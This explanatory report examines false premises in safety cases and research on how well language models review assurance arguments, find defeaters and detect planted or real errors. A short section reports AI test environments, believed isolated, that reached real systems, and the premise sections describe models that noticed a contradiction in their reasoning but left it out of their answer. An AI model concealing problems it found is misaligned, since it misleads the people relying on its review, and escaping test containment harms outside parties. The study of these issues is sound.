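Nimrod is the least clear of the four examples of a consistent but wrong specification, because much of what was wrong was visible in the safety case itself. The extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* show that 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the fatal hazard was among these unfinished entries. A reviewer who knew nothing about aircraft could have refused to pass the safety case in that state, and a language model asked to list the unfinished hazards would probably have found them in seconds.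 But finishing the entries would not have been enough to make the safety case sound, since somebody could have closed them all by citing 30 years of safe flying.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" and "audits of process only" among the faults of the military's safety cases. His review had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". A new name might make writers less inclined to assume safety from the start, but they would not have learned about the duct from it.

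### Software with a mathematical proof

The strictest check of consistency is a formal proof that a program meets its specification, in which a computer verifies every step. Programs with such proofs are therefore a strong test of whether agreement between documents can guarantee a working system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers and has to keep their copies of the data in agreement, even when machines crash or messages are lost.

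The researchers read the code, fed the programs faulty network traffic and disk errors, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the difficult rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and nine of those could make a server crash or hang. Two were in specifications and three in the tools that build and check the proofs. (The paper's text gives the number of tool bugs as four, but its table and descriptions contain three.)

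Most of the bugs came from false assumptions that the proved code relied on. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose a message or deliver it twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. Verdi's developers assumed that a record on disk would be complete. If the server crashed while writing one, it read the partial record when it restarted and crashed again, and this happened on every restart.

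A library that Chapar used had a more obscure fault, which the library's documentation did not mention. If a message was too long to send, the library kept the first part in memory and could attach it to the next message, so servers might store data that no user had sent. Even the proved code could fail, because the proof did not account for memory. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the list of what it had missed grew too large and crashed the server trying to help it catch up.

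The bugs in specifications and tools weakened the proofs, though they did not make the programs misbehave. IronFleet's code carries out each request only once, even if it arrives twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. Worse, when the prover crashed, another tool failed to detect the error message and reported success. After such a crash, that tool would pass any program, including one that asserted something false.

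The developers confirmed all the problems. However, IronFleet's developers understood the guarantee differently, so they did not consider the missing requirement a bug. Chapar's developers replied that its guarantee holds if the network has the properties they stated. This is correct, but the people who run the program still need to know whether their network has those properties.

Tests could have exposed most of the false premises. The team built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts writing to disk and checks whether the proof tools reject bad programs. The work is manageable because nearly all the bugs were in the parts that connect proved code to everything else, which typically total a few hundred lines.

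The proofs still seem to have worked on what they covered, because the researchers found no protocol bugs in the proved programs. They also sampled 555 bug reports, covering one year, from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 concerned the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the proved programs were research prototypes with far fewer features.

A careful reader could have found a few of the 16 bugs without running anything on a network. One of Chapar's test programs checked that a post was not empty at a point the program could reach only if the post was not empty, so the check could never fail. It should have checked the photo that went with the post.

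### Test environments that were not isolated

When AI developers let a model attempt something dangerous in a test environment, they rely on the premise that the environment is isolated. In 2026, Anthropic and others disclosed that test environments they had believed were isolated had reached real systems.

Developers may rely on the test environment being isolated when they let the model act freely, treat whatever it meets as a dummy, and record the result as a measurement of what the model could do. If the environment is open, all three decisions are wrong, and the recorded results may describe real damage to someone else's property. A test plan may repeat throughout that the environment is closed, as the clinic's documents repeat the 10 minutes, but the repetition isn't evidence that it is closed. Someone has to examine the environment itself, and examine it again after each change.

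### Four kinds of false premise

These cases contain false premises about the environment, people, components or tests. Some involve more than one kind, but separating the kinds helps because different people hold the evidence about each.

| Premise about | What people relied on | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | An aircraft on the runway soon presses on both legs or spins its wheels | Speed, wind and water delayed both signs at Warsaw |
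| People | Pilots recognise a wrong stabiliser movement and correct it at once | Three crews facing several alarms each responded differently |
| Components | A software library leaves nothing behind when a message fails to send | It kept part of the message and could add it to the next |
| The tests | A test environment has no connection to real systems | It had one |

A reviewer with broad knowledge is most likely to catch false premises about the environment. Textbooks explain that some networks deliver a message twice, and that water on a runway can stop tyres from gripping. A language model could well have asked about either. It would have had less information about the fault in the software library, which the documentation omitted, or about the Nimrod's duct, where the useful evidence was in the records of flight tests some 20 years old.

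Premises about people are hard to question for a different reason. They often sound like common sense, and in the case of the 737 MAX a regulator's guidance also supported them. A reviewer who asks whether a trained pilot can recognise a runaway stabiliser will be told yes, which is true in a quiet simulator. It would be better to ask what else the pilot will be dealing with at the time, but the reviewer can't learn that from a document that leaves out the other alarms.

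False premises about tests do the most damage to a review because they spoil the evidence that could expose other false premises. Boeing had simulator results to support its claim that pilots would respond well, and a reviewer who demanded evidence would have received them. IronFleet's developers could have produced a report of a successful proof from a tool whose prover had crashed. In both cases the reviewer would have had the record of a real test. To see the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know how the testers had set it up.

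## How well do language models review safety cases?

People reviewed the documents in those cases. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well language models do the same work. In most of their studies, they check whether a review is specific and plausible, which is easier to judge than whether it is right.

### A test with four models

Yu and colleagues published the most direct test in November 2025. They collected five published assurance cases, which cover a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts trajectories, a lane management system, a highly automated car, and an instant-messaging server. The last is a security case. Each case has between 24 and 76 elements, which makes it much smaller than a 500-page safety case.

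GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four of the cases, applying one of the four review stages at a time. The researchers tried three prompts. The shortest contained the case, an explanation of the notation and a description of the stage. The second added step-by-step instructions to find each issue, describe it and suggest a repair. The third also included the remaining case with a review that a person had written. They ran every combination five times:

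4 models × 4 cases × 4 stages × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews

Each model also rated the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The average ratings fell between 2.5 and 3.75, and DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest. Nobody had established how good the cases were, so a 3 might have been fair, harsh or lenient. The models also agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings are 2s and 3s, so it may understate the agreement here, but a developer would still be unwise to treat such a rating as a measure of a case's quality.

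The researchers then assessed the reviews themselves. Two of them read a sample and agreed on guidelines, and one of the two rated all 960 on three measures, again with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst:

- Informativeness: does the review explain concretely what is wrong, where and why?
- Coherence: is the review free of hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical statements that a model presents as fact? (This is not the coherence of a document whose parts support one another.)
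- Usefulness: would the review help the people who are developing the case?

The prompt made a large difference. With the shortest one, the models often gave generic advice, and GPT-4o's average over all three measures was 3.59. The step-by-step instructions improved it to 2.33, but adding the worked example made it slightly worse, at 2.49. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, improved from 2.92 to 2.02 with the instructions and to 1.95 with the example as well. Averaging the four models' scores with the worked example gives these results by stage:

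| Stage | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Well-formedness | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Expressive sufficiency | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Criticism and defeat | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The reviews were most useful on well-formedness, which a reviewer can judge from the text alone. They were very informative but only moderately useful on criticism and defeat, because the models could explain an objection in detail even when the developers didn't need to hear it.

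### Faults the models found and missed

Some of the cases had structural faults that the researchers knew about. For example, every element should have its own label, but the pump's safety case used G3 for two claims, one about giving the patient too much of the drug and the other about giving too little. In one review, GPT-4.1 listed all five duplicated labels. More often the models missed some, though they consistently found at least half. They also overlooked some claims that the writers had marked as unfinished.

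The first G3 claim, that the designers had dealt with overdoses, had no support. DeepSeek-R1 noticed this and asked for test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini noticed it too, but wrongly added that the second G3 claim also had no support. It had apparently confused the two claims because they shared a label. A developer who acted on Gemini's review would have wasted some time looking for a gap that wasn't there.

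The models did worst on expressive sufficiency, partly because they complained that documents cited in the cases were vague. The researchers had not given them those documents, and counted the complaints as mistakes that would not help a professional who had the documents. That is reasonable as a measure of convenience, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the evidence ought to say so, and marking down these complaints may also penalise some of that honesty. Ideally, the models would have said that they could not check the claim without the document.

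### Good reviews that miss a false premise

None of the three measures tests whether a model caught a false premise. Suppose a model reviewed the clinic's specification and wrote that the term "answer" needs a definition and that the 10-minute allowance should cite the staffing plan. The review is coherent because nothing in it is made up. It is informative because it names the passages and explains the problems, and the clinic's engineers would probably find it useful. Even if they made both changes, patients would still wait 90 minutes at night.

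The coherence score did reflect some omissions, since Yu and colleagues counted a failure to list every duplicated label as a hallucination. But the assessor could notice only omissions visible in the text. If one of the published cases rested on a false premise about pumps or roads, the assessor had no record of it and so could not have marked a review down for missing it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for their assessment, and they attribute this to companies' secrecy and security concerns. To measure how many false premises a reviewer catches, researchers need documents with premises they know are false, so other experimenters plant errors.

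### Lists of objections

A reviewer who can't examine the system can still suggest what might be wrong with it. Several groups have asked language models for defeaters, which people would then investigate.

An early study, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), tested whether GPT-3.5, now a very old model, could produce the same defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) as human analysts. It used 61 claims about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams, and 6 claims about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. The model saw one claim at a time and no description of either system. Two of the researchers judged how well its defeaters matched the 123 that the analysts had written. The model fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

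Some of those 17 required knowledge of the system that the model did not have. The model also had trouble with defeaters that questioned an assumption built into the claim. One claim concerned a safety device that detects the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether 10 MHz was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal might cause the device to permit the beam when it shouldn't. GPT-3.5 produced no defeater about the choice of signal. This is weak evidence about current models, but the example resembles the clinic's 10 minutes, because the choice of signal could be wrong even if every other statement about the device were true.

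The model did better with general knowledge. It suggested five new defeaters for the drone that the researchers considered reasonable, including that the drone might use up its battery dodging birds, which attack drones fairly often. It also produced some far-fetched defeaters, such as budget problems. The matching score did not penalise these, because it counted only how many of the analysts' defeaters the model had found.

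*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes two evaluations with more demanding judges. In one, three reviewers rated 171 generated defeaters on whether each stated what was wrong, where in the case, and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% contained hallucinations too serious to repair. In the other, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. A defeater counted as a success if they added it to their case, and they added about 32% of the model's defeaters. The practitioners and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed, and the practitioners thought the tool was especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

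Viger argues that hallucinations do little harm here because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. This is convincing if engineers treat each defeater as a question to investigate, but less so if they treat the list as a complete assessment of the case. An engineer who has answered all 20 objections may then feel that the case is sound even though the list omitted the objection that mattered.

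The practitioners' decisions also don't show which defeaters were true. An engineer can sensibly add "the sensor may give wrong readings" to a safety case without knowing whether the sensor does. Ratings of how concrete a defeater is don't show whether it is true either. "Nurses may take longer than 10 minutes at night, because fewer are on duty" would get the top rating both at this clinic and at one where the nurses answer in five minutes.

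### Scoring the objections automatically

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate the judging as well. They used the defeaters that GPT-4 had written for Viger's first evaluation, about the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two human reviewers had marked each part of a defeater 0 if it was absent or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. The researchers trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to predict these marks.

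The human reviewers often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same mark to the "why" part of 42 of the 75 defeaters, slightly fewer than expected by chance given how often each reviewer used each mark. The researchers trained the classifiers mostly on defeaters that the reviewers had marked the same way and tested them on the others.

The paper reports an average F1 score of 0.84 for its preferred classifier. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The 0.84 seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer, so if one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, a classifier that never predicts 0 cannot be wrong. Against one reviewer at a time, the preferred classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 on the "what" and "why" parts. It also graded more generously than the reviewers. In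 the cruise control test, it gave a 2 to the "why" part of 40 out of 42 defeaters, while one reviewer gave a 2 to 27 and the other to 22.

Rohlinger and colleagues conclude that their method makes the assessment less subjective. The method does make the assessment more repeatable, since a program can apply the same rule every time. But the rule comes from the marks of two people who disagreed about what counts as a good reason, and neither was marking whether the defeater was true.

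### Doubts about the evidence

Two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman, reviewed the research on these uses of language models and were unimpressed. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) found 14 works, only 8 of which studied whether the method was effective. Some of the 8 tested a model's knowledge of the notation, such as whether a claim can have several others beneath it. The answers are in online manuals, so a model could pass such a test without being able to assess an argument.

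Other studies, like *CoDefeater*, checked whether a model could reproduce the defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so a model might have been repeating text it was trained on. The examples were also small academic ones, which leave out much of what real certification requires. And if a model finds more or fewer defeaters than people did, nobody knows which number is right. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown that the method works.

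They would also like to see comparisons with simpler alternatives. If a model has absorbed common patterns of objection from its training data, an engineer with a printed checklist of those patterns might do as well. This experiment would be easy to run and probably more informative than another set of ratings. They warn that supervising a machine's review is a different task from reviewing, and that we don't know how well people do it.

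Their wider argument, that language models produce text without regard for the truth, is weaker. Their example is a Google search about safety cases for PES, presumably programmable electronic systems. The AI summary confused this with personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. One wrong answer is little evidence of how often better models go wrong. Their criticism of the studies doesn't depend on this argument, though, and also applies to much of Yu and colleagues' later work, which used small, published safety cases too. Yu and colleagues concede that some of these cases may have been in the models' training data.

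### A field report from charity research

GiveWell, which recommends charities on the basis of detailed research, has a similar problem to the developers of safety-critical systems. Its reports rest on many premises, and its staff don't have time to attack all of them. From May to September 2025 it asked AI models to find weaknesses in its research on six programmes, including water chlorination, bed nets and treatment for malnutrition. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the procedure:

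1. ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. A model received the summary, GiveWell's published report and some internal material. It had to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each mattered, and keep the best 15.
3. GiveWell's researchers read the criticisms and chose which to investigate.

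This took about 75 minutes of staff time per programme. The researchers counted a criticism as a success if it was worth following up, and about 15% were. The rest were based on misunderstandings of the work or seemed unlikely to affect the conclusion. GiveWell's informal impression was that the share had risen to around 30% by December 2025, mainly because newer models made up less and interpreted the research more accurately.

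The same faults recurred. To support a reasonable worry about chlorine dispensers, one model cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. Models criticised data that GiveWell does not use. They made precise claims, such as that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%", without a sound basis. According to a shorter account by GiveWell, they also could not filter their own output, so the researchers had to do all of it.

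Even so, a model did find a probably false premise in one of GiveWell's estimates. GiveWell had estimated the benefit of treating malnourished children by comparing their weight before and after treatment. A child's weight fluctuates, and programmes admit children when they are at their lightest, so some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. The numbers could all have been consistent, but they relied on the premise that the treatment caused the whole gain. Statisticians call this problem regression to the mean, and statistics textbooks cover it, so a model could recognise it without knowing anything about the children in the programmes.

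A model suggested that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credited to bed nets. GiveWell thought this plausible and planned to check whether it had allowed enough for changes since the original trials. Most of the studies behind its estimate date from before 2000.

Several other criticisms matched problems that GiveWell's staff already knew about but had left out of the material they gave the models. This was a rough test of whether the models could find known weaknesses, but GiveWell did not count how many they missed. It also has not rigorously compared the method with having its researchers spend the same time reading the literature.

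The models were least helpful with bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied in depth. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell says that much of the benefit came from finding where GiveWell's reports differed from published research. He adds that the method works poorly for newer programmes with little literature, such as malaria vaccines. That is discouraging for safety documents, because a new system has little literature and its developers have usually read it.

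On its blog, GiveWell reports more success with another tool, an AI model that catches errors in the organization's cost-effectiveness calculations under human supervision. That task is closer to the well-formedness stage, where Yu and colleagues' models also did best.

An outside developer blames GiveWell's method for the poor results. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* argues that GiveWell asked too much of a single prompt, and describes a six-stage pipeline that uses several AI agents. The claim may well be right, but it comes from the person who built the pipeline and needs an independent test.

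### The stages that the evidence covers

The evidence is best for well-formedness, because anyone can count the duplicated labels and unsupported claims in a text. The models of early 2025 caught many of these faults but not all, so a developer who needs to find every duplicated label should use an ordinary program, which can catch them all. The evidence on comprehension and expressive sufficiency is little more than one assessor's ratings.

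On criticism and defeat, the studies show that models can produce objections and that engineers consider a substantial minority of them worth keeping. This is a narrower finding than "models can criticise safety cases", because nobody systematically checked which objections were true or counted how many false premises the models missed. The studies also provide almost no evidence about how well models audit the evidence in a safety case, which Yu and colleagues left out.

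None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. GiveWell had the impression that the share of useful criticisms doubled within months, which suggests that the older results understate what current models can do. Anthropic's review of its draft risk report used a much newer model, but one review is not enough to estimate an error rate.

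## How often do language models notice a false premise?

Researchers can test whether a model notices a false premise by putting a mistake into a sound text. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models this way with mathematics problems.

### Checking on request and noticing unprompted

The researchers planted four types of mistake:

- A new statement contradicts one already in the problem. In one example, a library has 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but another sentence gives the German share as 20%.
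- A new statement contradicts something that follows from the others. A girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount as 182 yards.
- The problem is sound but comes with a half-finished solution that contains a mistake, and the model has to finish it.
- The problem comes with a faulty solution, and the model has to answer a different question on the same topic.

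There were 100 problems of each type at each of three difficulty levels, or 1,200 in all. Each had three versions: a sound one, a flawed one, and a flawed one with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Another model judged whether each answer pointed out the mistake.

On average, the 15 models pointed out the mistake in 26% of cases without the instruction to check and 66% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini improved the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate without the instruction, at 40.5%. Size helped much less than the instruction did. Among the Qwen3 models in their ordinary mode, the largest noticed 24.7% of the mistakes without the instruction and the smallest 20.6%, but telling the smallest to check raised its rate to 59.9%.

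An AI reviewer whose instructions mention only clarity, structure and completeness is much like the unprompted models. A developer who wants it to check the premises should say so explicitly.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including several from the newer Qwen3.5 family, on recommendation requests that contained a flawed premise. On average, they detected 51.5% of the flaws unprompted. That is twice the earlier average, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much of the gain comes from better models. Once a model had detected a flaw, it could usually locate it and respond sensibly, so the main difficulty was detection.

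Telling a model to check doesn't always help as much as it did with the mathematics problems. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models looked for 145 known errors in scientific manuscripts. They found 12.1% when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the simple request, neither model caught any case in which the text reversed the direction of a trend, even when it could see the figures.

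### Knowing without saying

A model that doesn't mention a false premise may have missed it, or may have noticed it and left it out of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Li and colleagues could sometimes see which had happened. In the yarn problem, the model noticed that 182 yards contradicted a quarter of a skein, rechecked the numbers several times, and decided to ignore the quarter. Its final answer gave a total of 364 yards for the girl and her grandmother and didn't mention the conflict, so someone who read only the answer would have thought the problem was sound.

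The researchers suspect that o3-mini and o4-mini do the same, because both find most mistakes when asked but report few unprompted. The length of o3-mini's responses fits this explanation. On the easiest problems, its responses were 3.9 times as long when the problem contained a mistake, so something in the flawed problems was evidently causing it difficulty. Yet across all the problems, it pointed out only 14.4% of the mistakes unprompted. The gap between the prompted and unprompted rates doesn't prove that a model had already noticed the mistakes, since telling it to check may make it look for mistakes when it otherwise wouldn't.

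Experiments on models' internal activity can help separate the two failures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five language models, some of them very small, on real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. When asked directly whether each question's premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B rated nearly all of the premises as sound, with an average score of 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others.

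The researchers measured how well such scores separate the two groups. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen false-premise question is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the models directly gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for the fifth. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity did better than any of the models' own answers, but still scored only around 0.7. The models therefore had only a little more information than they expressed, and for these models and questions, failing to recognize false premises seems to have been a bigger problem than failing to mention them.

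The two failures need different remedies. A developer can reduce silence by asking the model to list every possible problem it found, including those it resolved by itself, but no instruction will make it report a fact it doesn't have.

### Local and carried-through errors

Of the four types of mistake in the mathematics problems, models noticed direct contradictions most often, and DeepSeek-V3 pointed out more than 55% of them unprompted. Models did worse when they had to work something out before the contradiction appeared, and worst with the half-finished solutions. They also did worse on harder problems, with DeepSeek-V3 noticing about 48% of the mistakes in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest.

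All four types are local errors. A local error conflicts with another statement in the text or with something the text implies, so a patient reader can find it by comparing statements and redoing calculations. A carried-through error agrees with every passage that depends on it, because the writer used the same false premise throughout. In the clinic's specification, the 6-minute queue allowance would be a local error, and the 10 minutes for the nurse is a carried-through one.

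A model's score on local errors may not reliably predict how it handles carried-through ones. Scores on the mathematics problems fall as the contradiction becomes less obvious, and a carried-through error may contain no contradiction at all.

### Real mistakes in published papers

Scientific papers resemble safety documents more than mathematics problems do, because they are long and technical and use evidence to support a conclusion. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 papers containing 91 real errors, not planted ones. The papers' own authors had admitted all of them, correcting 59 and retracting their papers over the other 32. The errors include 37 in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images, and 18 cases where the text, tables and figures gave different values.

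In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, and none of the other nine models found more than 10.1%. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported were on the list of recorded errors. Experts who examined a few of the models' reports thought it very unlikely that the others included real errors missing from the list.

A single reading was also unreliable. When the researchers counted errors that o3 caught in any of four attempts, its detection rate rose to 37.8%. Detection also depended heavily on the type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of those images.

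Newer models do much better on at least part of this test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 of the errors in equations and proofs, all from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into parts, gives the harder ones more computing time, has separate agents examine each part, and checks the combined report against a web search.

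The paper's comparison of these results with o3's 21.1% exaggerates the progress. That figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images. Jayaram and colleagues also graded less strictly than the original study, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. They acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable. The corrections and retractions had also been public for longer by then, so the newer model might have learned about some of them in training. Even so, 26 out of 29 is impressive, and it makes the 2025 scores a poor guide to what a current system can find in a proof.

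One of the 29 errors helps explain why proofs suit this kind of review. A paper on Banach spaces relied on a false claim about certain maps between spaces. Gemini missed the false claim in a single reading, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A mathematical text defines the objects it discusses, so a reviewer can often test a claim without outside evidence, which isn't possible for a claim about how people work at one clinic.

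The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the 29 errors, but it does report a survey of researchers who had an earlier version of the tool review their papers before they submitted to two conferences. At one conference, 55.8% of 124 respondents considered its comments mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and at the other, 64.8% of 733 did. Over 90% at both called the comments mostly or very helpful, so many evidently found a review useful even when much of it was wrong.

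SPOT contains few carried-through errors like the clinic's, because Son and colleagues discarded any error that a reader could detect only with another paper, a dataset or computer code. This was fair to the models, which received only the paper they were checking. But it means that a model could score high on SPOT and still miss every false premise that someone would need outside evidence to expose.

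### Mistakes planted in sound papers

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, came closer to carried-through errors. They took papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 damage them in three steps:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, while keeping the surrounding text coherent.
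3. Fresh copies of the model discard errors that are invalid or too easy, including any that they find when told the paper contains one.

Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's passed the third step. Discarding files that would not compile left 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read them and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts per paper, starting with the most serious.

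GPT 5 did best. Its first excerpt contained the planted error in 9.0% of papers, and at least one of its ten did in 39.1%. The other four models reached between 19.8% and 35.2% with ten excerpts. GPT 5 returned about 8.5 excerpts per paper, so a person using it would have read roughly this many excerpts for each planted error it found:

8.5 / 0.391 ≈ 22

Some of the other excerpts may have pointed to real weaknesses, or to the same error twice, so they can't all be counted as false alarms. The researchers did not measure a false-alarm rate or ask human reviewers to look for the errors.

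GPT 5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had planted, even though another copy of it had already searched for them and missed them. The second round used more lenient grading and a different file format, which may account for part of this. But like the repeated attempts on SPOT, the result suggests that one clean report from a model is weak evidence that there are no errors.

These errors were better hidden than those in the mathematics problems because the damage could extend over several passages. People who checked a sample of 118 found no surface contradictions, but Xi and colleagues required every error to be detectable from the text alone. In a smaller sample of 58, the checkers rejected one error because a reader could not identify it from the paper. A false premise about the clinic's night shift would have failed the same check.

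*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested newer models on a similar task by planting errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 found 72.2% of the errors in the machine-learning papers in one set-up, but only 36.7% with a different combination of set-up and papers. A catch rate therefore depends on the reviewing procedure and the papers as well as the model, and a developer who quotes one for the model alone leaves out much of what determines it.

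Errors in citations are particularly relevant here because a manuscript can misreport another paper without contradicting itself. In astrophysics, a system that always retrieved the cited papers found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, the same system found 53.3%, while several systems that were not required to retrieve the cited papers found between 57.8% and 60.0%.

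Planted errors may also differ from the ones people make. According to *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), an experiment with 100 errors in ten papers, nobody knows how common each type of error is in published research. If a model is good at finding the types that experimenters tend to plant, its score will overstate how well it finds real errors.

### Wrong arguments marked by experts

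Some carried-through errors conflict with well-known facts, so a reviewer who knows the subject can catch them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects many of these errors in five datasets that cover medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The medical set contains GPT-4's answers to difficult exam questions, which are usually wrong, along with its arguments for them. For the science set, specialists edited false explanations until they thought a non-expert with internet access would believe them. Such an argument can be consistent from its first wrong step to its wrong conclusion.

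The researchers asked five models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old now, but the study is still valuable because people attempted some of the same tasks. On the medical questions, one clinician recognised 44.4% of the flawed answers and correctly named the error in 34.4%. Almost all the models did better on both measures. So a human reviewer is not always a high standard for judging a model, at least on questions the researchers chose for their difficulty.

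The result was the opposite for Lojban, where an expert recognised 86.7% of the flawed sentences and every model recognised far fewer. People have published a lot about medicine and very little in or about Lojban, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, models should do worst on facts that nobody has published.

A model can also reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. GPT-4o recognised flawed science solutions about as well as the best models but was much worse at identifying the errors in them. If the model's explanation is wrong, a developer may change a sound part of the document and leave the false premise in place.

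The hardest task in the study used explanations that reached the right verdict about a computer program through faulty reasoning. Human experts identified the error in only 26.4% of them, and the models also did poorly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. They also note that the experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the errors may have been ambiguous. The finding is still worrying for safety documents, because most systems work most of the time, and a reviewer who already believes a system is safe may not look closely at the argument for it.

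### Fabricated research

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models notice a false premise carried through a document. GPT-5 wrote papers about AI experiments that nobody had run, and three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The researchers set the pass marks by having the same reviewers score 200 real conference submissions.

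Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers in each of the six batches passed the stricter of two thresholds, and between 49% and 82% passed the more lenient one. For comparison, the conference accepted 31.7% of its real submissions that year.

At least one reviewer raised a concern about research integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers, again depending on the batch. But the reviewers often gave papers a score high enough for acceptance despite raising such a concern. o3 did so for 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged, and o4-mini for at least half, although o4-mini flagged so few that its figures are less reliable. A developer who reads only the final score would not see these concerns.

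### False alarms

A reviewer that objects to everything will catch every false premise, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a test of database requests, is well designed to measure both. It pairs each of 1,800 flawed requests with the sound request it came from, and a model should refuse the flawed request and answer the sound one.

Few of the other tests report both rates, but *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) does. It audits a model that runs on the user's own device. The model confidently answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. It almost never refused a sound question. Three comparable small models were much less likely to make up an answer.

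Jiang and colleagues also measured both rates. They mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and told the reviewers to look for fabrication, either as part of a normal review or as their only task. The table shows these results beside two human scores from Recchia and colleagues.

| Reviewer and task | Flawed items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician, medical answers | 44% | 8% |
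| Human programmers, arguments about code | 92% | 7% |
| On-device model, questions with false premises | 31% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1, looking only for fabrication | 24% | 12% |
| o3, reviewing and looking for fabrication | 82% | 45% |
| o3, looking only for fabrication | 98% | 84% |

When o3 had no other task (last row), it caught nearly every fabricated paper, but it also falsely accused most of the honest researchers, as the final column shows.

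Its results as part of a normal review are more interesting. It failed to flag 18.4% of the fabricated papers and 55.1% of the real ones, and the ratio of those rates measures how much the absence of a flag lowers the odds of fabrication:

18.4 / 55.1 = 0.33

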